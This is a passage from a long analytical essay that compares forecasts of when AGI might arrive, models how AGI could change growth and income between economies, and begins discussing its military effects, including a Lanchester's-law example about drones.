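| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Slightly earlier than in April |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI Futures Project | A superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
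| Free Press Journal, January 2025 | Dario Amodei | AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 or 2028 |
| Tom's Guide, October 2026 | Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Negele and colleagues, December 2025 | Review of forecasts and trends | AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | Plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier |

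### What each date refers to

The expert panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely that was and, if it happened, in which year they expected it. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of arrival before 2100 and, assuming it did arrive by then, a 25 per cent chance by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 per cent, and the chance by the end of 2036 is lower. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which would be in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

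The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when more than half of its panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be some time after it does. The institute revised its first report on the panel after a critic found an error in how it had handled a question of this type, according to comments below its *Introducing LEAP*.

The AI Futures dates are for automated AI research, not AGI. Lifland and colleagues define an *automated coder* as AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. A *superhuman AI researcher* is, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both could arrive well before AI can run a tax office, unless the automated researchers quickly solve the remaining problems, as the group expects. In November, Lifland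 and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development by much.

The title of *AI 2027* is misleading. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. When AGI might come soon but might also take decades, the most likely year is well before the median, which is the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived.

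The harder Metaculus question requires general robotics, which AGI as defined here does not, while a system short of AGI could satisfy the easier one. Metaculus forecasters therefore probably expect AGI between 2028 and 2032.

Some forecasts don't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term. Benaich grades his predictions each year, and of last year's ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he will have to decide what "AGI" meant before he can grade this one next autumn.

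### How wording alone moves the date

AI Impacts' surveys show how much forecasts depend on the question asked, because they put two versions of it to the same population of researchers. One is about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is about *full automation of labour*, meaning that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. In the latest survey, researchers gave even odds of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098.

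The 56-year gap is hard to explain because the two definitions hardly differ. An occupation consists of tasks, so AI that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Researchers may picture whole jobs, such as a surgeon's, more concretely than "every task", and so notice more obstacles. The gap was even larger in 2023, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

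So 2042 is an imprecise estimate despite its strict definition, because researchers asked about much the same event in different words gave a date two generations later. Survey dates also depend on how the answers are analysed. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst must fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

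Only about 10 per cent of the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey replied. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

### How much weight recent trends deserve

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI can still differ on whether the past two years are a good guide to the next ten. Negele and colleagues cite Epoch AI's 2023 review of forecasts for transformative AI. Formal models gave a combined chance of about 8 per cent by 2030 and 27 per cent by 2050, whereas people using their own judgement gave 25 and 57 per cent. Some of the models base their estimates on how often ambitious research goals succeed, and hardly at all on what current AI can do. This keeps one impressive year from shifting their forecasts too much, but it also means the forecasts adjust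 slowly when the pace of progress really has changed.

The AI Futures Project is at the other extreme. In April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder would need, from three working years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey that month, the best 80 per cent horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about 10.4 doublings, which would finish in early 2031 at the old rate and in autumn 2029 at the new one. The lower threshold brings the date forward by only another six months. But Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year before autumn 2029, so he must also expect the trend to speed up. Lifland and colleagues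 concede that people strongly disagree about this, and that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder.

They now prefer a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly (uplift − 1) doubles, then extend that trend to the level they expect from an automated coder. They subtract one because an uplift of one means no help. If uplift were 2 today and the target were 9, (uplift − 1) would have to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings. This method is closer to what the group wants to predict, but it needs a reliable measure of uplift, and engineers' own estimates are poor.

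*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a similar date. It projects from recent trends that AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but calls these extrapolations tentative.

Forecasters who rely on recent trends often revise their dates. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only one of the forecasters it follows moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. Metaculus users seem to have moved to later dates overall. Their median for the harder question was 2031 in late 2024, according to Negele and colleagues, and October 2032 by July 2026.

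METR's November finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before prompted the latest round of revised forecasts. Until then Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of his group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now all the group's forecasters think one will probably arrive in 2027. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 at a little under half and worries that some people are overreacting. The finding is a reason to expect earlier dates than before, though he is right to be wary of building a baseline on one company's last twelve months.

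### The case for later dates

The argument for later dates is that the abilities AI still lacks differ in kind from those that have improved, so trends in coding and mathematics are weak evidence of when the missing abilities will arrive. This argument is compatible with continued progress.

Hassabis thinks researchers must solve three problems before AGI is possible. Today's models don't update their knowledge from experience, they lose track of details over long tasks, and they make elementary mistakes alongside expert work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

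Alexander adds that the top of the human range may be much harder for AI to reach than the bottom, because there are fewer examples to learn from. He also expects the world to run short of compute around 2028. In its latest five-yearly report, the expert panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence finds that scaling is already running into limits of data and compute, according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*.

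Many researchers also doubt that current methods are enough to reach AGI. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of them thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19 per cent thought today's methods were enough.

One reply is that a breakthrough need not take long. In the same survey, 22 per cent said AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five, or 66 per cent in total. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18 per cent of the sample must think that AGI needs a breakthrough and is at most five years away. The field has had such breakthroughs before, but we can't tell from them when the next will come. The survey's sample of 103 people is also small.

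A second reply is that sceptics have misjudged what current methods can do. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called this "pure fantasy". Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. This should reduce confidence in claims that language models can only recombine what people already know.

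It is much weaker evidence against the point about learning on the job, because a machine can check a proof. Naam grants that AI forecasters have often been "stunningly accurate" about benchmarks, but he sees the gap between their forecasts and real work growing every month. If he is right, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still expect AGI years too early.

### Who has been right so far

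Over the past 18 months, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI capabilities and revenue would grow. Todd scored his own predictions and other people's. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, more than most panelists did, but it reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90bn by the end of 2026, but they passed $100bn in July.

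AI researchers made the largest forecasting error. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have done so in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result.

These experts' forecasting record justifies moving their AGI dates earlier, but nobody can say by how much. I don't think it shows that the dates are decades too late. By Todd's scoring, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They underestimated AI's performance on tests more than its effect on the world.

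*AI 2027* was more accurate than most forecasts, although it predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, but others can check many of the predictions because they were numerical. At 65 per cent of that pace, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect it to take longer if growth in compute and staff slows, not counting any help from AI.

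None of this is a track record on AGI itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" in past predictions, with people placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, though the evidence for this pattern is limited. AI Impacts' surveys only partly fit it. The time they forecast until AI could perform all tasks fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024, a drop of 27 years over an eight-year period, but 18 years is within the usual 15 to 25.

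### Insiders' knowledge and interests

AI company leaders see unreleased models months before anyone else, and they raise money on the promise of future progress. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AGI more seriously. That aim is respectable, but it also gives him a reason to choose a striking date.

Their public predictions have often come true late. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three of their predictions for 2025 as misses. Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Amodei that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The site has settled only five forecasts, which it picked itself. Amodei's prediction was not far off, since by May 2026 AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic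 approved.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. If the same factor of one to three applied to Hassabis's estimate of two to three years, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Longer predictions may not be off by the same factor, but company leaders would have to be much more wrong than they have been recently for AGI not to arrive by 2036.

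Researchers at AI companies and those outside them also disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Nearly all could imagine AI agents becoming autonomous AI developers, but academics were more sceptical than company staff that explosive growth would follow. Company staff may know more, or people who already believed AGI was near may have been keener to join those companies.

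Zvi reports that METR's team, which had access to internal data at Anthropic, found substantial acceleration it had not expected. This is some evidence that insiders' short dates are not mainly salesmanship, because if they were, outsiders who saw the data should have come away less impressed. It therefore seems wrong to dismiss insiders' forecasts because of their interests, though sensible to add a few years to them.

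### The chance of AGI by 2036

The forecasts imply very different probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a probability below 20 per cent. Interpolating linearly between Alexander's dates of 2034 and 2045 gives about 55 per cent. Metaculus users give more than 50 per cent even on the question that includes robotics, and the company leaders and the AI Futures Project would presumably give much higher probabilities.

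For AGI in the sense used here, these sources can support a probability of anywhere from about 30 to about 80 per cent within a decade, and both figures are judgements. The lower figure is above the expert panel's because the panel was forecasting AI that outperforms top-tenth professionals in *every* desk occupation, a much higher bar than matching people at most cognitive work. Forecasters of this kind have also lately underestimated progress. The upper figure is well short of certainty because the most confident forecasters assume that no government or company will slow development by much, and because nobody knows how long it will take to develop AI that can learn on the job and judge reliably.

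Averaging the forecasts wouldn't produce a better number, since they concern different events. Most of the forecasters also study the same METR charts and read each other's updates, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. An average taken in October would also have been out of date by mid-November because of one report about one company.

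## Whether AGI would make some economies outgrow others

Economists' estimates of how much AI will speed up growth range from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30 points. The estimates differ mostly because economists make different assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI can do. The lowest estimates are for AI much like the models of 2023 and 2024, and the highest are for machines that can replace almost any worker. AGI, which need not do physical work, falls in between. Over several decades, AGI could make one economy far larger relative to another. The change by the end of 2036 would probably be much smaller, because even if AGI arrived early, growth rates would have only a few years to diverge.

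### How machines that replace workers speed up growth

Countries can build machines much faster than they can add workers. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes today's economy as

Y = A F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is the level of technology. F describes how capital and labour combine. If a country keeps adding machines without adding workers, each new machine adds less output than the last, because fewer people are free to operate it. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth high, and rich countries depend mainly on better technology to grow.

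Once AI systems and robots can do everything that workers do, the formula becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

M is the stock of these machines. A country can now build labour in the same way as it builds capital.

In a common version of the function, capital is raised to the power 0.3 and labour to the power 0.7. Doubling capital alone then raises output by 23 per cent, while doubling both doubles output. A country cannot double its human workforce in a few years, but it could double M as fast as it could produce chips, power stations and robots.

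#### Reinvestment

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how fast an economy could grow by spending part of its output on more AI workers. It follows earlier research in defining explosive growth as 30 per cent a year or more. It puts the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of the human brain's computing power and 2023 chip prices.

The average American worker produces nearly $200,000 of output a year, so at first such a machine would pay for itself in about a month. The return would fall as AI workers became plentiful relative to buildings and equipment, so the model divides investment between the two. Growth would still exceed 30 per cent a year, without any further advance in technology, if the economy invested a fifth of its output, an ordinary share for a Western country.

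That growth rate depends heavily on an AI worker costing $15,000. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output to grow that fast. Falling chip prices could solve this problem, since Erdil and Besiroglu cite a halving about every two and a half years, which would bring $150,000 below $10,000 within a decade. But their $15,000 figure leaves out the robot body that physical work requires, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000.

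#### Automated research

AI that does research would also raise A, the level of technology. New ideas become harder to find, and the estimates that Erdil and Besiroglu use imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 per cent. Growth would still accelerate, because an economy that doubled its capital, its AI workers and its research would eventually produce 2 × 1.25, or 2.5 times its previous output, and could then complete the next doubling sooner. This acceleration would continue until something ran short.

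Epoch AI combined these mechanisms in a simulation called GATE. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), its standard settings give world growth of 30 per cent a year by 2035. They also imply that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would have been about $25tn, roughly a fifth of world output. Investors spent far less, so the simulation is more useful for exploring what might be possible than for forecasting.

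The economists who built these models are more cautious about growth than their main projections suggest. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect average American growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years. He and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, so they presumably think it much less likely by 2036.

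### The case for small gains

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets a far smaller number by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to Cunningham, the inputs are that about 20 per cent of American tasks are exposed to AI and that firms can profitably automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on these tasks. Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7 per cent over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the rise in GDP higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 per cent, because higher productivity also attracts investment.

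Acemoglu suspects that even this estimate is too high, because early studies measured tasks that AI can learn easily, whereas many of the remaining tasks depend on context.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs are for AI that can help with only a small part of the economy. If AI could do half of all tasks and saved half of the labour cost on each, the same formula would give a productivity gain of about 14 per cent, twenty times his estimate. That figure is rough, because the method is designed for small changes. His estimate is therefore of little use for predicting growth after AGI, though it is a good reason not to expect much from AI that falls well short of AGI.

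Most other forecasts lie between the extremes. According to Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*, the IMF estimates that AI could add up to half a percentage point to annual world growth over the medium term, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) estimates that it could add 0.4 to 1.2 points to its members' annual productivity growth. These forecasts are also based on how much current AI helps the workers who use it.

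Growth could also be slow even if AI is very capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles earlier general-purpose inventions. Negele and colleagues describe this as the view that organisations and institutions limit a technology's impact. For example, a hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system must still rewrite its procedures, settle who is liable for errors and persuade its doctors to trust the results.

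Cunningham reports estimates that electricity took about 30 years to raise productivity, and that productivity booms have typically begun about 20 years after a breakthrough, when about half of businesses have adopted it. If AGI arrived in 2030 and followed the 20-year pattern, its boom would start around 2050.

AGI could spread faster than electricity did because firms can reach it through computers they already own, and because it could do much of the reorganising itself, such as rewriting software and training staff. But it couldn't change a licensing law or make a regulator approve its use. Adoption is therefore likely to be faster than in the past but not immediate, and it may take longest in health, education and government, where rules and public trust matter most.

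### Work that stays slow

The *bottleneck* objection to explosive growth is that the tasks that remain slow limit the whole economy, however productive the others become. Suppose half of an economy's work is physical and half is office work, and AI makes the office work almost free. A builder could then have a hundred architects for almost nothing, but would still need bricklayers. If nobody changes jobs and extra designs cannot make up for missing bricklayers, output does not rise at all.

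Erdil and Besiroglu reply with a formula. If a fraction f of tasks remains unautomated, output can rise by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. It is negative, and a more negative value means a tighter bottleneck. A plausible range, based on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, is −0.14 to −1.2. With f at 10 per cent and ρ at −1, output rises a hundredfold. Moving everyone into the remaining tasks multiplies output by ten, and having unlimited amounts of everything else multiplies it by ten again.

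Output would rise far less than a hundredfold if AGI could do only desk work. A 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham also summarises, puts cognitive work at about 60 per cent of the value an economy produces. AGI that did most of this work would leave roughly half of all tasks to people. With f at 50 per cent and ρ still at −1, output would rise fourfold. If abundant office work could not make up for scarce physical work at all, output would only double, and only if the displaced office workers took physical jobs.

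The speed of a rise matters as much as its size. A fourfold rise means growth of about 15 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but less than 5 per cent a year if it takes thirty.

The formula also favours AI by assuming unlimited machine effort on every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that all the computers in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. Studies of capital and labour also don't necessarily show how well one kind of worker, such as an architect, can replace another, such as a bricklayer.

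*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) presents the conclusions of an IMF workshop for economists and AI experts in December 2025. In one model discussed there, Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu divide the economy into work that can be done on a computer and work that needs a physical presence. As AI takes over the first kind, workers move to the second, where they share a fixed stock of tools and buildings. Wages may rise at first and then fall, and output eventually levels off. Explosive growth would require a major structural change.

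Capable robots would be such a change. Korinek expects AGI to design robots that can do any physical job, if people have not done so first. This is a strong argument against the idea that physical work will limit growth for ever, but a much weaker one for the years before 2036, because someone would still have to build the robot factories and then make hundreds of millions of robots.

### What the economy shows so far

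Individual workers often become much more productive when they use AI. *AI and Trade* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites experiments with gains of 14 to 55 per cent on tasks suited to AI. But the effect is hard to find in national statistics. Era Dabla-Norris of the IMF said in October 2026 that there was "much less" evidence for whole economies (Financial Express). Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, explained that businesses still make little use of AI in their core work.

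The World Bank's *Making AI work* reports that generative AI has more than three billion monthly users, yet global productivity has not risen. One explanation is the *J-curve*. Firms first spend money and staff time on reorganising, which lowers measured productivity, and the benefits come later. That may be right, but early productivity figures would also be disappointing if AI were never going to raise productivity much, so today's figures can't show which explanation is correct.

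American output per hour grew by over 2 per cent in 2025 while it barely rose in the euro area and Britain, according to IPE's *AI in Europe*. This gap is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because American productivity was outpacing Europe's long before chatbots existed, and a single year's figures also reflect energy prices and the business cycle.

The labour market has also changed little. The OECD paper *The employment impact of AI* finds no widespread loss of jobs to AI in the organisation's 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, though early-career and low-skilled workers appear to face more risk than others. Machines are not yet replacing workers on the scale that the growth models require.

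AI companies' revenue has grown quickly but remains small beside the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100bn in combined annualised revenue in July, which is about 0.08 per cent of world output. Revenue understates the benefit to customers, who would not pay for AI unless it was worth more to them than its price. But even if AI were worth ten times what they paid, the total benefit would be less than 1 per cent of world output.

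If investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and firms that expect a boom want to borrow. Barhoumi and colleagues find little sign of such a rise, which suggests that investors, who stand to lose money by misjudging growth, do not expect an explosion soon. They may be wrong, since most forecasters have lately underestimated AI.

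### What different growth rates do to the ratio

The table shows how the balance between two economies would change under these models if only one of them benefited from AI. The other grows at 1.5 per cent a year throughout. The three-year figures cover the time from AGI's arrival, if it comes at the end of 2033, to the end of 2036. The ten-year figures cover the full decade.

| Growth of the leading economy | Ratio multiplied by, after 3 years | After 10 years |
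|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's highest figure, 1.6% extra GDP over a decade | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Fourfold gain from automated desk work, spread over 30 years | 1.15 | 1.6 |
| 10% a year | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 18% a year, from a model by Korinek and Suh | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| 30% a year, as in GATE | 2.1 | 12 |

American output would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 times the EU's if it grew by 10 per cent a year for three years while the EU's grew by 1.5 per cent a year. On Acemoglu's figures, the ratio would stay at 1.4 even if Europe gained nothing from AI.

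Growth rates of 10 per cent or more by 2033 would need either large numbers of capable robots or much faster adoption than for any earlier technology. The second row seems closer to what AGI could do without robots, and even that may be too high for the first three years, since technologies usually spread slowly at first. A shift of 15 per cent in three years would still be large. At the growth rates now forecast for 2027, the ratio between the United States and the EU would change by less than 3 per cent in the same time.

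Whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2033 would therefore affect the economic balance in 2036 more than many of the disputed questions about the technology. An earlier arrival would also give rivals more time to adopt AI, and no row of the table accounts for them doing so.

### Why gains differ between countries

The table assumes that the rival gains nothing from AI, which is unrealistic because countries without a leading developer can buy access. The OECD and the IMF have studied how much these countries would gain. One OECD study of the G7, a group of large rich economies, is summarised by Cunningham. It estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, and up to 50 per cent less in several others. If one country gained 1.3 points a year and its rival half as much, the ratio between them would change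 by about 7 per cent in ten years.

Britain is in the faster group, although it owns few of the leading models. It has large finance and technology industries, where AI can help with many tasks, and the OECD expects its firms to adopt AI quickly. These estimates suggest that what an economy produces and how fast its firms adopt AI can matter more than where developers train the models.

Similar differences appear within Europe. The IMF's *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) projects that AI adoption will raise European productivity by about 1.1 per cent over five years, with larger gains in richer countries. These countries have more office work, and their higher wages make automation more profitable. Cunningham reports gains ranging from about 2 per cent in Luxembourg to less than a quarter of that in Romania. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), an IMF working paper,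 estimates that regulation could reduce the gains by over 30 per cent if it halved AI's usefulness in the areas it covers.

The IMF gave EU ministers much the same forecast in September 2026, about 1 per cent over five years, according to Tuoi Tre News' *IMF tells EU ministers AI could boost growth but increase economic strains* (2026). This adds less support than it might seem to, because the 2025 working paper borrowed Acemoglu's method and shares its weakness. Its forecast describes the spread of today's AI, so ministers should not read it as a forecast of what would happen after AGI.

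Trade spreads some of the benefits across borders. In Yıldırım's model, when foreign firms use AI to make things more cheaply, the countries that import from them gain even if they adopt no AI themselves. But firms in slow-adopting countries lose customers to those foreign rivals. Ireland trades so much that it gains almost as much from AI adoption abroad as from its own, and its total gain exceeds America's. France, which is larger and more self-sufficient, gains little from adoption abroad.

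For the EU as a whole, cheaper imports do not make up for slow adoption. Its share of world income stays roughly stable if it adopts AI as fast as its trading partners, but falls by 2.5 to 4.1 per cent over ten years if it lags. The EU produces about 18 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, so in the worst case, a 4.1 per cent fall in its share, it would lose about 0.7 percentage points, which is a real loss but far from a collapse in European power.

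The history of information technology suggests that economies with equal access to a technology can gain unequally from it. For decades after the Second World War, productivity grew faster in the EU than in the United States. Kammer (2025), in *National-Level Priorities to Lift Growth in the EU*, dates the reversal to the late 1990s, when information technology raised American productivity sharply. European firms could buy the same computers and much of the same software. A gap in AI use might open in the same way, even if Europe had full access to the technology.

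About 50 participants in the IMF workshop worked through two scenarios closer to AGI, in which AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In both, they expected rich countries to gain most, particularly the United States because it is home to the major AI providers. They also noted that rich countries could face more political resistance, because more of their workers do jobs that AI could take. They expected poorer countries to grow too, but by less, and thought cheap robots might undermine export-based growth by bringing manufacturing back to rich countries. India could face similar pressure on its large exports of office work. These forecasts rest on informed judgement rather than measurement.

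### Who collects the gains

The value that AI creates can go to the companies that own the models, chip makers, the firms that use AI or those firms' customers. The split depends mostly on competition at each stage.

*Model owners* keep more of the gains from AGI if there are few of them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that a few American and Chinese companies could dominate the world market, because they can sell the same system everywhere and nearly every industry will need it. They would then control a large part of the world's cognitive labour. He presents this as a dangerous possibility, not a forecast. It depends on rivals being unable to catch up cheaply.

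Falling prices suggest that customers have benefited so far. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using some frontier models has dropped by over 99 per cent. Competition has evidently stopped developers from keeping most of the value of older abilities. It might limit the price of the newest model less if only one company had that model, and participants in the same workshop expected economies of scale to favour a few firms.

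Chip makers and other hardware suppliers are paid before anyone knows whether AI will raise productivity. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) already shows a boost to growth in supplier countries. That boost may not last as long as the gains of AI users, because it depends on continued construction of data centres.

Firms that use AI keep the savings only until their competitors use it too. Competition then lowers prices, and the savings go to consumers. A country that owns no models could therefore still gain a great deal. If several suppliers compete to sell AGI at close to its running cost, most of its value stays with the buyers.

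#### When a buyer loses

A country that buys AI from abroad risks replacing wages paid at home with payments to a foreign supplier. If foreign AI does all the work for which domestic firms now pay 100 in wages, the buying country's national income changes by what the displaced workers earn in new jobs, minus the price of the AI. The figures in the table are invented. They assume that wages are taxed at 40 per cent and profits at 25 per cent, and that firms keep their savings as profit.

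| | Paid to foreign supplier | Firms' savings | Wages in new jobs | National income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 40 |
| Cheap AI, decent new jobs | 30 | 70 | 60 | 130 | 41.5 |
| Cheap AI, poor new jobs | 30 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 29.5 |
| Expensive AI, decent new jobs | 90 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 26.5 |

With cheap AI and decent new jobs, the buying country is 30 per cent richer even though it owns no AI. With poor new jobs, national income doesn't change, but the government loses more than a quarter of its revenue because income has moved from heavily taxed wages to lightly taxed profits. With expensive AI, every firm that buys it still saves 10, but the country as a whole loses 30 once the wages that former employees no longer earn are included.

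Complete automation would make new jobs more likely to be poorly paid. Korinek argues that when machines can do everything people can, wages fall towards the cost of the machines. In the model he built with Donghyun Suh, growth reaches 18 per cent a year while wages fall by about 85 per cent, even though everyone remains employed. A fall on that scale would threaten tax systems everywhere, but countries that own the AI could tax its profits instead. Countries that buy AI from abroad would have to raise more from their own companies and consumers, or try to tax foreign suppliers that could book their profits elsewhere.

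Where profits end up also affects later growth. If an American company uses its earnings from European customers to build data centres in Texas, it adds to the stock of AI workers in the United States. Barhoumi and colleagues expect capital to move towards countries with reliable energy, clear rules and good access to data. An economy that buys AI from abroad could therefore gain from cheap AI every year and still fall behind, because its payments and some of its savings would finance faster growth elsewhere. It could avoid this by attracting some of the data centres or by owning shares in the companies that build them.

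## Whether AGI would shift military power

AGI would probably strengthen the armed forces that used it first, though some capabilities would improve sooner than others. Gains in cyber operations, planning and drone control could come within months, because they depend mostly on software. New kinds of weapon would take years, since countries would have to build and test them and train crews. AGI is very unlikely to give any country a large enough lead to disarm a nuclear-armed rival by the end of 2036, but governments might still fear such a lead and go to war to prevent it.

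*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The owner would have to apply it to particular tasks, and it would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. How much a military would gain therefore depends on whether it is now short of skilled thinking or of shells, ships and trained crews.

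### Weapons research and production

Negele and colleagues set out the argument that automated science would speed up military innovation so much that enemies would have little time to adapt. AGI could compare thousands of missile designs in the time a team now spends on one, and write the guidance software too. But it could not shorten a flight test or make a rocket motor's propellant cure faster.

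Suppose a new missile takes two years to design and another six for testing, building factories and training crews. If AGI cut the design stage to a month, the missile would still take just over six years. The first missile designed with AGI would be ready in 2036 if AGI arrived in 2030, or in 2039 if it arrived in 2033. These figures are invented, and a government at war would take more risks and finish sooner, but most of the delay comes after the design stage.

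Software avoids much of this delay, because an army can load a better targeting program into drones it already owns. AGI would therefore probably affect militaries first by improving their existing equipment. According to *Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper PLA Daily, many people think today's large models can do no more than this.

AGI could also help factories produce more from the same resources. If it helped every state equally, though, China would keep the advantage in industrial scale that Negele and colleagues describe. Faster economic growth would pay for more factories, but they too take time to build.

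### Large numbers of cheap drones

Western armed forces have long relied on small numbers of very expensive weapons. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a study for the RAND Corporation, suggests that AI will favour larger numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the study's reasoning, which uses a formula from the First World War, Lanchester's square law:

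fighting strength = q × N²

In this model, a force's strength is qN², where q is the quality of each aircraft and N is the number of aircraft. N is squared because each extra aircraft adds firepower and also gives the enemy one more target to deal with. For example, 300 excellent jets with a quality of 9 have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, while 950 simple drones with a quality of 1 have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left.

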